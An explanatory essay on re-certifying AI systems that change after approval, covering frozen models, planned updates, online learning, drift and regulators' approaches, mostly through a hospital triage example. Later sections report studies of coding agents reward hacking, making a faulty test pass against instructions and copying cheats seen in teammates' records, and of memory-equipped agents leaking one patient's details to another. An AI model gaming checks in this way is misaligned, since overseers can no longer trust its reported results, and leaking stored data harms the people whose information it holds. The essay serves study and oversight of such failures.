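# Re-verifying AI systems that keep learning after certification: frozen models, planned updates and bounded online learning

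## What a certificate covers, and why learning in service undermines it

Certification is a formal decision to allow a system into use. A medical regulator clears a diagnostic program for sale; an aviation authority grants type approval to an aircraft and its software; a manufacturer in the European Union completes a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk AI product. The details differ, but in each case somebody tests a particular system and judges the results, and the permission applies to the system that was tested. Machine-learning systems fit this arrangement badly because their makers can keep training them after the decision, and some systems change their own behaviour in response to the data they receive in service. The usual remedy is re-verification, which means repeating some or all of the tests behind a certificate because the system or its surroundings have changed.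 Re-verification takes time and data, so rule-makers must decide how much change to allow between rounds of tests.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital triage model scores each patient on arrival in the emergency department and flags those likely to deteriorate seriously within 30 days. Sensitivity is the share of true cases (patients who do deteriorate) that the model flags. Specificity is the share of all other patients that it leaves unflagged. The regulator certified the model at a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and set a minimum sensitivity of 0.85.

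The hospital sees 20 true cases a week. At its certified sensitivity the model catches 18 of them, and at the minimum acceptable sensitivity it would catch 17. Ward staff are unlikely to notice one more missed case a week. They also learn the right answer only 30 days after the model's output. About 86 more true cases arrive during this label delay.

### What holds up a test result

The figure of 0.90 depends on the hospital running the same parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) that the regulator tested. It also depends on the software's stated use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approves software for a specific indication. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes an indication as a population, a disease and an intended use.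 The test data have to come from that population, and the developer must not have trained on them. In its glossary of digital-health terms, the FDA asks for test data independent of the data used for training and tuning.

The remaining step is to infer from the model's results on those patients how it will do on next year's. Part of this is ordinary statistics. Suppose the test set held 400 true cases and the model flagged 360. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity then runs from roughly 0.87 to 0.93, safely above the minimum. But the interval accounts only for chance in which 400 patients were drawn. It applies to future patients only if they come from the same population and are assessed by the same model.

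Feng and colleagues write performance as m(f, P), where f is the model and P is the population, meaning the joint distribution of patients and outcomes. The regulator measured m(f₀, P₀), the performance of the original model on the original population. A patient who arrives a year later depends on m(f₁, P₁), the performance of the model in use by then on the population at that time.

If training has changed the parameters, f has changed, and the old result is still good evidence, but about a model that nobody is running. If the patients have changed, the hospital still runs the f that the regulator tested, but P is different and the test data no longer represent the hospital's patients. A hospital can also change P by its own decision, for instance by running an adult model on children, which departs from the stated use as well. The inference fails in either case, but a changed model needs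 a new test even if the population is the same, while a changed population calls for new test data even if the model is the same.

### Four ways to treat a model after certification

A frozen model is one whose parameters do not change after certification. Medical regulators call it "locked", and the FDA's glossary also requires that the same input always give the same output.

A planned update replaces one frozen model with another. The developer trains the new version away from live use and tests it before anyone decides whether to release it.

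Online learning removes that decision, because the system changes its parameters from live data while in use and no person approves each change. Bounded online learning does the same within limits fixed at certification. These limits may restrict how fast the model changes, how far it changes in total, which of its parts can change, or which outputs it can produce.

Other names for these are in use, and some are misleading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which is not. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) avoids "online learning" because readers may take it to mean learning over the Internet. "Adaptive" is worse because its meaning varies even within the FDA. *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA (2026), uses it for models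 that change in distinct versions, which is close to "planned update", while the agency's glossary gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual learning in general.

The basic operation of online learning is short enough to write out:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

Suppose the triage model gave a patient a risk of 0.30 and raised no flag, and 30 days later the records show that the patient deteriorated. The correct output was 1. A loss function turns the gap between 0.30 and 1 into a penalty, and the gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast that penalty would rise if the parameter increased slightly. The update multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters, which moves each one in the direction that would have made this error smaller.

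In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of risk model, the gradient for a parameter is the predicted risk minus the right answer, multiplied by the parameter's input. For a predicted risk of 0.30, a right answer of 1 and an input of 1, the gradient is (0.30 − 1) × 1 = −0.70. At a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter of 0.500 becomes 0.500 − 0.01 × (−0.70) = 0.507. If only this parameter changes, an identical patient now gets a predicted risk of about 0.3015.

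No clinician would notice the difference after one step, but the steps add up, and a patient who scores just under the cut-off in March may score just over it in June with the same readings. Each step reduces the error on one patient, who arrived a month ago, and the formula doesn't include sensitivity or the minimum of 0.85. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model can fit recent data too closely and lose what it had learned from older data when developers simply continue training it on new cases, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

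The FAA makes the same practical distinction in aviation, between systems that have finished learning and systems that keep learning in service. Every new version of a learned system goes through safety assurance before it flies. With a system that is still learning, it is "not possible to qualify each version", so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The agency treats how to do this as a research topic.

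### When the world changes and the model does not

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the right answers. In the notation of *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), the first kind, covariate shift, changes P(X), the mix of patients, but leaves P(Y|X) alone, so a patient with given readings faces the same risk as before. The second, concept shift, changes P(Y|X), so the same readings now indicate a different risk.

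The first kind can be enough to break the certificate, even though everything the model learned about the link between readings and risk is still true. Suppose the triage model catches 95% of true cases among patients under 75 but only 80% among older patients. If two thirds of true cases are under 75, overall sensitivity is 0.90, as certified. If the proportions reverse, perhaps because a large nursing home opens nearby, sensitivity falls to 0.85, the regulator's minimum, although the model's parameters have not changed.

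*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of an expert group that the UK medicines and devices regulator convened. It cites a breast-screening evaluation in which a software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images. The rate at which women were called back for further checks tripled, even though the AI model had not changed.

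Drift in the relation has other causes. An authority may revise the criteria for diagnosing a disease, or a hospital may start treating a condition earlier, so that patients who would once have deteriorated no longer do. Sometimes the model itself causes the drift. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of sepsis prediction, where alerts prompt early treatment, which changes the patients' physiology, the tests that doctors order and the link between readings and outcome, all at once. They also count a change in how common the outcome is as a separate type, called target drift. Sensitivity and specificity are the usual measures for yes-or-no classifiers partly because they tend not to depend on how common the disease is, but this doesn't hold when the kind of case changes as well as the number. In practice, several types of drift probably occur together, and *A Causal Framework* describes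 such joint shifts as the most realistic category.

The distinction matters for detecting drift because a hospital can compare this week's inputs with last year's immediately, but can detect a change in the relation only once the right answers arrive. That takes at least 30 days for the triage model and far longer for some products. GRAIL, a company developing a blood test for early cancer, ran a study that used a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months as the reference answer.

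### The dilemma

The evidence collected to certify a model still applies if the model is frozen, but the model can go out of date, at a rate that varies and has to be measured. Learning in service can keep a model current, but the model then changes faster than anyone can collect evidence about it.

Repeating the triage model's test with 400 true cases would take the hospital 20 weeks of patients and then another 30 days for the last outcomes. This is slow but works for a frozen model, because all 400 outcomes come from the same model. An online learner that takes a step for every patient with a known outcome would change at least 400 times over the same number of cases. The 400 outcomes would belong to 400 slightly different models, and the newest would have almost no record. How much this matters depends on how much the models differ. If firm limits keep them close together, the pooled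 outcomes are still useful evidence about the current one, which is the main argument for bounded online learning.

Planned updates avoid this problem, since each version stays fixed long enough to test. But when the developer refreshes the test data along with the model, a change in score may come from the new data rather than the update. Burgon and colleagues give a toy example in which performance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 between one version and the next, each tested on the data of its own time. If the old version would also have scored 0.8 on the new data, the update achieved nothing and the new patients were easier cases. If it would still have scored 0.6, the whole gain came from the update. To tell which happened, the developer has to keep the old version and run it on the new data.

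Most general-purpose AI models have so far been kept frozen in service. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting. It warns that if continual learning becomes practical, a model that was safe when tested could lose its safety training by accident or because malicious users feed it poisoned data.

### Where the policy question came from

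Medicine was the first field to face the question of what happens to an approval when the product keeps changing. The question seldom arose with drugs, because altering an approved drug is logistically hard, but software is quick and easy to change. For years the FDA dealt with this by clearing locked algorithms. Feng and colleagues say it approved no others, though the agency's own word was "typically". An important change to the algorithm then meant another premarket review. González and colleagues note that this process was slow and expensive, and they cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data.

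In April 2019, the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* suggested an alternative that would let a manufacturer submit its future changes for review together with the original product. The submission would describe what the manufacturer intended the algorithm to become as it learned, and how the manufacturer would make and check each change. If the agency accepted both parts, later changes within those bounds would need documentation but no new review. The FDA issued the paper for discussion only, not as draft guidance, and noted that the full scheme might need new powers from Congress. The idea has since become formal guidance in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). EU law now has a comparable route, though *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) still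 lists the assessment of continuously learning systems as a matter for research.

Within months, *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) objected to the proposal. It argued that the choice between locked and adaptive systems misses the central risks of medical AI, which it identified as both kinds of drift and the instability of the models themselves, and it called for continuous monitoring of how systems perform as their surroundings change. This seems right as a reply to anyone who treats freezing as a safety measure in itself, since the mammography model had not changed at all. But the distinction between locked and adaptive systems still matters when a hospital has to explain a problem. If monitoring shows that a frozen model's sensitivity has fallen, the hospital can look for the cause in its patients, equipment or records. If the model has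 also been learning, that is another possible cause, and the hospital has the same 20 cases a week to work out which one is responsible.

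## Choosing between a frozen model, planned updates and online learning

How much users lose by keeping a frozen model depends on how fast it goes out of date. Researchers have measured this in medicine and several other fields, and the case for each policy starts from their findings.

### How frozen models decay

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) is the classic medical study of frozen models. The team used records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predict which inpatients will develop a kidney injury, then ran each model, unchanged, on nine later years of admissions. All seven kept their discrimination, the ability to score patients who will develop an injury above those who will not. But their calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often injuries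 happen, got worse, and every model came to predict too many injuries. The excess grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network, which can represent more complicated relationships.

A hospital that checked only discrimination would have found nothing wrong. But a doctor who treated patients at a predicted risk of 20% would have treated more and more patients whose real risk was below 20%.

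In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and measured how the error grew with the time since training. Quality fell with age in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined gradually, while others held steady for a long time and then failed abruptly. In others, the average error barely changed but individual errors became more erratic. Abrupt failure is the hardest pattern for a policy-maker to deal with, because a long record of good performance doesn't help predict it.

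*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts deaths in hospital, with data on 143,049 adult inpatients in Toronto. The study found harmful data shifts linked to patients' demographics, the type of hospital, the source of admission and laboratory tests. Updating the model when drift appeared improved its performance during the Covid-19 pandemic. The shift was faster in the breast-screening case that Rotalinti and colleagues cite, where a single software update to the mammography equipment caused it.

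None of these studies gives a rate that a regulator could apply to a new product. The 91% figure counts every model that got worse, including any whose decline was too small to matter. But the studies do establish that a developer who proposes to freeze a model for years should have to show that its performance will last, rather than leave others to show that it won't.

### The case for freezing

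The best argument for freezing a model is that what people learn about it stays true. A doctor who notices in May that it underrates patients with kidney disease can still allow for that in November. An investigator can rerun the inputs from a bad case and get the same output. The record also grows. After a year the hospital has about 1,040 true cases, all scored by the same model, compared with 400 in the original test.

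But the model may be getting worse as this record grows. González and colleagues argue that by the time a manufacturer has identified a decline, it is already too late, and the product has to leave routine use until somebody has updated it. A hospital that freezes its model and sets no date for replacing it has in effect decided to wait until a decline is identified, and then to do without the model during retraining and approval.

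### Why aviation has kept to freezing

Aviation has kept to frozen models more firmly than medicine has, largely because of how it certifies equipment. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how a safety engineer lists the ways a function can fail, grades the effects from catastrophic to none, and sets an acceptable probability per flight hour for each. The grade determines how much evidence the developer must produce. If a component's parameters keep changing in flight, the ways it fails can change too, which would put the engineer's list and probabilities out of date.

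Their own test case shows that the same learning rule could be only a nuisance in one part of an aircraft but unacceptable in another, depending on the grade. They built a system that recognises which device someone has plugged into an aircraft computer by measuring its electrical response. If the system detects nothing at all, the failure has no safety effect in cabin lighting, because the emergency lights still work, but it is hazardous in the emergency lighting itself. If the system mistakes some other device for a lamp and drives it as one, it could start a fire, which counts as catastrophic.

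The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024) covers offline learning, "where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval", and excludes online learning. This exclusion limits the scope of the guidance and does not prohibit online learning, but the practical difference is small because a company seeking approval for an online learner would have no guidance to follow and no agreed way to show compliance.

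EASA is cautious about frozen models too. Under the same paper, it will at first accept no machine-learning component at the two highest levels of criticality, and it will accept models trained without labelled examples only at a low level. It expects to revisit these limits as experience grows. EASA would therefore not initially accept the emergency-lighting version of the lamp detector, which Luettig and colleagues place at the highest level, even with its parameters frozen.

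EASA's proposed rules go further than the Concept Paper. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, made Issue 02 the basis of the work. The result was Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA presents as detailed specifications for the safe use of AI in aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposal, EASA explains that online learning during operations is "not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Learning has to happen offline, and the organisation has to introduce each new version through a controlled and documented change process, with monitoring in service to detect deviations. EASA would therefore allow frozen models and planned updates but not online learning. The notice is still a proposal, and EASA plans another to connect it to the existing rules for each branch of aviation.

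EASA announced no change to this in 2026. The EASA (2026) notice on Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which the agency released for comment in June, lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and highly automated systems as additions, but does not mention online learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a system practises in an environment and receives rewards for good results, does not have to continue in service, because a developer can do all the training in a simulator and freeze the result before anyone flies with it. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September says that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, among other things, and raises the question of how operators will detect data drift, but does not mention online learning either.

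The American position is more open on paper. The FAA's 2024 roadmap calls for separate assurance methods for learned AI, which is static in operation, and learning AI, so it leaves open that an authority might one day approve either. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, the roadmap says that engineers can assure a learned system during design and validation. The agency worries that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile", according to *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify machine learning of any kind.

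I think other fields should read less into aviation's example than its firm rules suggest, because aviation has hardly any record to learn from.

Luettig and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in entertainment systems. The industry is therefore waiting for a method of assuring online learning before trying it, and has not rejected it because of bad experience. Engineers have, however, flown adaptive flight controllers on research aircraft.

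Freezing a model is also less of a problem in aviation than in a hospital. EASA asks developers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a component should work, and to detect inputs that fall outside it. A landing-guidance system can withdraw its guidance in weather beyond that range and leave the approach to the pilot. A hospital's emergency department can't limit its intake in this way, so its model will be used in a setting that includes patients unlike those in its training data.

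### The case for planned updates

A planned update gives the hospital a fixed model that fits recent patients and that somebody can test, approve and later reinstate. When drift is slow, planned updates offer most of the benefit of online learning. The developer can retrain on old and new cases together, compare the candidate with the current version on the same patients, and reject the candidate if it does worse.

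But this arrangement works only if the updates happen, and González and colleagues describe why many have not. European manufacturers need an audit from a notified body, a private organisation authorised to assess products. In July 2023, only seven of the 35 notified bodies on one tracking list offered an audit within a year. A triage model that lost one point of sensitivity each quarter would lose four points during a one-year wait. Change plans, which let a regulator approve later updates in advance, exist largely to remove this delay.

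A manufacturer may be unable to retrain a model from scratch because privacy law required it to delete the original data, or because it can't afford to train a very large model again. It then has to continue training from the existing parameters and guard against catastrophic forgetting. González and colleagues report success with rehearsal, in which the developer saves a sample of old cases and mixes them into the new training data. If a hospital can't keep any images, the developer can instead use methods that approximate the old cases.

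An update can also help some patients and harm others. A new triage model might catch more cases among people over 75 and fewer among younger adults, while its overall sensitivity stays the same. González and colleagues want manufacturers to state before approval how they will settle such trade-offs. This seems right, because a developer who has already paid for an update has a strong incentive to judge the trade-off acceptable.

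### The case for online learning

Online learning makes the most sense when the world changes faster than anyone can run a test, and correct answers arrive quickly and in large numbers. Few medical products meet both conditions, but some software does.

Cursor, an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a September 2025 post on its website, the company described training Tab by reinforcement learning on users' responses. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. The company released a new version, recorded which suggestions users accepted or rejected, trained on those responses and released the next version. Each round took one and a half to two hours.

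The post illustrates the reward with a simple scheme. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accepted 28% more of those it made.

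Each version is fixed while it serves users, as in a planned update, but this is still online learning in batches if new versions go out automatically once training finishes, because no human decision comes between the live data and the changed model. If a person reviews test results and decides on each release, these are planned updates, however frequent. A rule about "continuous" updating could miss the automatic case, so a rule should be based on who releases each version and on what evidence.

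Cursor can work like this because it handles so many requests. At 400 million a day, it receives about 25 million in 90 minutes, whereas the triage model needs 20 weeks to collect 400 true cases. A programmer can also delete a bad suggestion in a second. Even so, fast feedback often measures something slightly different from what the user needs. Cursor's reward measures acceptance, not correctness, and a programmer may accept code that contains a fault and discover it weeks later.

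Another objection to online learning is the loss of evidence described earlier, and a hospital also risks retraining on outcomes that its own model has shaped. The most important objection for policy is that an online learner can become worse between checks, and useful checks are far apart when outcomes take a long time to appear.

### Monitoring, consent and differences between hospitals

Babic and colleagues call the choice between locking an algorithm and letting it adapt the "update problem". Regulators who lock it give up the benefits of learning, but if they let it adapt, they accept changes that nobody has reviewed. Either way, the hospital needs monitoring to catch drift. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put continuous monitoring first.

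The argument depends on whether monitoring can detect harm in time. Suppose the triage model's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.85. The hospital sees 260 true cases in a quarter, which gives the measured sensitivity a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the 5-point drop would probably be detectable. But the hospital needs about 17 weeks to collect this data, 13 to see the patients and another 30 days for the last outcomes. By then, a frozen model that is drifting slowly will be only a little worse, while an online learner without limits could have become a very different model.

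Monitoring therefore makes the distinction between locked and adaptive models less important where feedback is fast and plentiful, as at Cursor, but the distinction keeps most of its importance where feedback is slow and scarce. Babic and colleagues are right that every policy needs monitoring, but that doesn't mean monitoring makes every policy acceptable.

A system that learns in service can perform differently over time at one hospital. If it learns separately at each hospital, its performance can also differ from one hospital to another at the same moment. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, call the first diachronic variation and the second synchronic variation. Both raise ethical questions that good average performance would not settle, including what patients have consented to and whether it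 is fair for the quality of care to depend on where they happen to be treated.

Even a frozen model gives different results at different hospitals, because m(f, P) depends on P as well as f. Local learning may narrow this gap by helping the hospital whose patients least resemble the training data. This is a good reason not to equate uniform parameters with fair treatment. But when each site's model learns separately, f differs too, so a warning from one hospital may not apply at another, and a doctor who moves between them has to learn the model's weaknesses again. A small hospital also supplies fewer cases to learn from, so its version may improve more slowly or follow chance fluctuations. Planned updates that go to every site together avoid most of these problems but fit each site less closely.

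### Criteria for choosing

The faster a model's performance drifts, the more there is to gain from updating it. If performance falls steadily, the average loss is half the rate of decline multiplied by the time between updates, so halving the interval halves the loss, though each further halving recovers less than the one before. The formula doesn't apply to sudden changes, such as new equipment, for which a hospital needs a check triggered by the event rather than more frequent scheduled updates.

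Label delay limits how current a model can be under any policy. The triage model can learn only from patients who arrived at least 30 days ago, whether it updates every minute or every month. In GRAIL's cancer study, an extreme case, the reference diagnosis came up to 30 months after the test, so an online learner could be adapting to patients tested that long ago. When the delay is long, continuous updating gains little, and a bad change goes unnoticed for at least the length of the delay.

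Good average performance is a weaker justification for a policy when errors are severe or hard to reverse. A user can undo a bad code suggestion, so a company can reasonably accept an occasional poor version in exchange for a better average. But the harm from a missed deterioration may be permanent. Severity depends on how the model is used, as the lamp detector example shows, so a developer who moves the same model into a more dangerous role should choose the policy again.

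Planned updates can only be as frequent as re-testing allows. Each re-test takes money and new cases, because a hospital can't use the same patient both to train a version and to test it independently. When tests are cheap and many independent cases are available, planned updates can be frequent enough that online learning adds little. When tests are expensive or independent cases are scarce, and drift is fast, neither freezing nor planned updates will work well. The remaining options are bounded online learning, if errors are mild and reversible, or not using the model, if they are severe.

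### A worked comparison

Suppose the triage model loses 1 percentage point of sensitivity at the end of each quarter, and the hospital replaces it once a year with a version that restores the certified 0.90. The model is then 0, 1, 2 and 3 points below its certified level in successive quarters, an average of 1.5 points. With 260 true cases a quarter, it misses about 16 more patients a year than it would at 0.90.

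Now suppose the hospital updates every quarter. Each update restores full performance, except for a 5% chance that a faulty version passes its tests and runs 5 points below the certified level until the next update. The average loss is 5% of 5 points, or 0.25 points, which is between two and three extra missed patients a year. In the worst quarter, sensitivity falls 5 points to exactly the regulator's minimum of 0.85, and the hospital misses 13 extra patients.

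On averages the quarterly policy wins easily. The chance of a faulty update would have to reach 30% before the two were level. A regulator who cares mainly about the worst quarter might prefer the yearly policy, but the comparison flatters it by assuming that the yearly replacement never goes wrong. If every update carries the same 5% risk and a faulty version also declines by a point a quarter, the figures change:

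| Time between updates | Average points below certified level | Worst possible quarter | Chance of a faulty update in a year | New true cases per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.75 | 8 points below | 5% | 1,040 |
| Six months | 0.75 | 6 points below | about 10% | 520 |
| Three months | 0.25 | 5 points below | about 19% | 260 |

Frequent updates produce more faulty versions, but each is in use for less time, so the expected share of the year under a faulty version is 5% on every update schedule. The yearly policy's worst possible quarter is now worse than any other policy's, and so is its average. Its remaining advantage is that staff face a faulty version in only one year out of 20.

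By the same calculation, online learning could add little here. If the decline is steady instead of arriving at the end of each quarter, every row loses another half a point on average. Online learning could recover at most that half point beyond quarterly updates, and the hospital would have to give up the test before each change to get it.

A single hospital sees too few cases for quarterly updates. The original test used 400 true cases, and one hospital sees only 260 in a quarter. In six months it sees 520, enough for a fresh test of the original size with 120 left for training. A hospital on its own would therefore do best with updates about twice a year and a way to withdraw a faulty version early, because a fault that lasted the full six months would lower sensitivity to 0.84. A manufacturer that can pool cases from several similar hospitals could move to quarterly updates.

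## Deciding what must be frozen besides the model's parameters

A hospital's triage system can change even if every parameter of its model stays as certified. The model calculates each patient's risk, but staff see only whether the patient is flagged, which also depends on a cut-off that someone entered on a settings page.

Suppose the department sees 1,000 patients a week who will not deteriorate. At the certified specificity of 0.85, the model flags 150 of them. Managers who want fewer false alarms raise the cut-off until the model flags only 100, and sensitivity drops from 0.90 to 0.84, below the regulator's minimum. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives a similar example from recruitment. A personnel department uses the vendor's configuration page to lower the shortlist cut-off on a screening tool, which may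 change the tool's risks without any new code or training data.

Systems built on large language models have many more parts like this. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text from its parameters and everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The context can include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), worked examples, documents found by a search, notes from earlier sessions and the user's request. Changing any of these changes the probabilities, so the f in m(f, P) has to stand for the whole system.

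Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, define a version of an AI data analyst as a model together with its prompts and tools. They add that even a fixed version can reach different decisions on the same data, because the software samples its output from a probability distribution. Even if nobody ever retrained it, such a system would fail the FDA's definition of "locked", which requires the same output for the same input.

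### Settings, instructions, tools and filters

In March and April 2026, users of the programming assistant Claude Code complained for six weeks that its quality had fallen. The model's parameters had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Its maker, Anthropic, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, listed by LeadDev. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how much the model works through a problem before answering. From 26 March, a bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning mid-session. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls. This hurt the quality of its code, and the company removed the line four days later.

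Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general and inconsistent decline. Anthropic says that neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. A hospital with 20 true cases a week could not separate the effects of three overlapping changes by looking at outcomes, so it needs a dated record of each change.

Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a search of patient records. If the hospital's laboratory system starts reporting glucose in a different unit, the same model receives a different number for the same patient. Filters are programs, often models themselves, that check the model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. A looser filter lets through outputs that the old filter blocked during the certification tests, so the tests never counted them.

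Outside vendors control some of these parts. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a moderation model that the company withdrew in October 2025, so products that used it as a filter had to adopt another. Vendors can also remove settings. In October 2026, Anthropic removed "temperature", which controls how random the output is, from the newest version of the interface that other software uses to call its models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, a request that includes the setting now returns an error in that version. A developer who fixed the temperature at certification can't keep it fixed after moving to the new version.

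### Behaviour that spreads through the context window

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how far context alone can change a model's behavior. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a live session of a model that could read files, write code and run tests. All the models had fixed parameters. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for about four fifths of the agents.

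Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer it expected.

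When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a line in the instructions telling them that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that line, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the line.

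Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Agents probably treat an acceptance label as permission, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that auditors had later overturned the acceptance. But agents can also learn a working method from the record, and labelling the cheat as rejected doesn't remove the method.

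For certification, the main question is how long such behaviour lasts. Of the agents shown an accepted cheat on their first problem, 70% also cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. Among agents that had started with an empty record, 32% cheated on the second problem. When a new agent inherited only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that baseline. The behaviour came from text in the context and largely disappeared when that text was removed, whereas a change made by training would have stayed in the parameters.

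These percentages don't predict how often deployed agents will cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But for the model used in most experiments, a certificate based on agents working alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7%, when the rate could reach 94% in a team. If agents will see each other's work once deployed, the certification tests should include a shared record that contains some bad work.

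### Stored memory and retrieved documents

Many agents keep notes between sessions. When a new request arrives, the software searches the notes and copies the relevant ones into the context window. Retrieved documents reach the model in the same way, but people usually write and maintain them. When a hospital replaces its sepsis protocol, an assistant that retrieves the protocol can give different advice the same day. The hospital normally wants this, but an outdated or mistaken document can affect the advice just as quickly.

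*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ordinary, harmless use makes an agent with memory less safe over time. Counting unsafe responses month by month would not answer this. When the researchers ran agents on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company, violations rose both with and without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

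The team therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and had the agent answer the same 40 requests with each copy, without storing anything new. They counted a violation only if the response was unsafe with memory but safe without it, and the unsafe content could have come from a stored item. One setting was a simulated medical practice with about 4,000 interactions, where the assistant might, for example, copy one diabetic patient's details into a reply to another.

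On the simulated office records, violation rates climbed to roughly 30–50% for memory designs that kept material for a long time and searched it widely, but stayed at about 10–20% for a design that used only recent material. Most of the upward trend remained after the order of the interactions was shuffled, which suggests the amount of stored content matters more than its sequence. These rates are far higher than a normal user would see, because the team chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. A random sample of requests gave lower rates with the same upward trend.

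Summarising an agent's memory also causes errors. In one example, the memory held two emails promising severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees. The software condensed them into a range, and the agent told a third employee to expect £20,000. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies repeated summarising as the main way stored memory drifts from the facts.

Such an agent's parameters are frozen, but testing it on the first day with an empty memory gives little evidence of how it will behave after six months. Online learning weakens test evidence in much the same way. A certifier can reduce this problem by testing with the memory empty, partly full and full. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating memory as a safety boundary of its own, with separate controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion.

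### An authorised update in a hospital chain

An AI system's inputs may come from another AI system. Schnurr describes an invented hospital that uses four, from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
- System B suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
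- System C monitors vital signs on the ward. It sets tight alert thresholds for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest, to limit false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates of who will deteriorate.

A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent population, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A change plan covers the update, so the update alone would probably not count as a substantial modification, the legal trigger for a new assessment. But the vendors of B and C validated their systems on A's old scores, so the new scores may fall outside the range of inputs on which either system has been tested.

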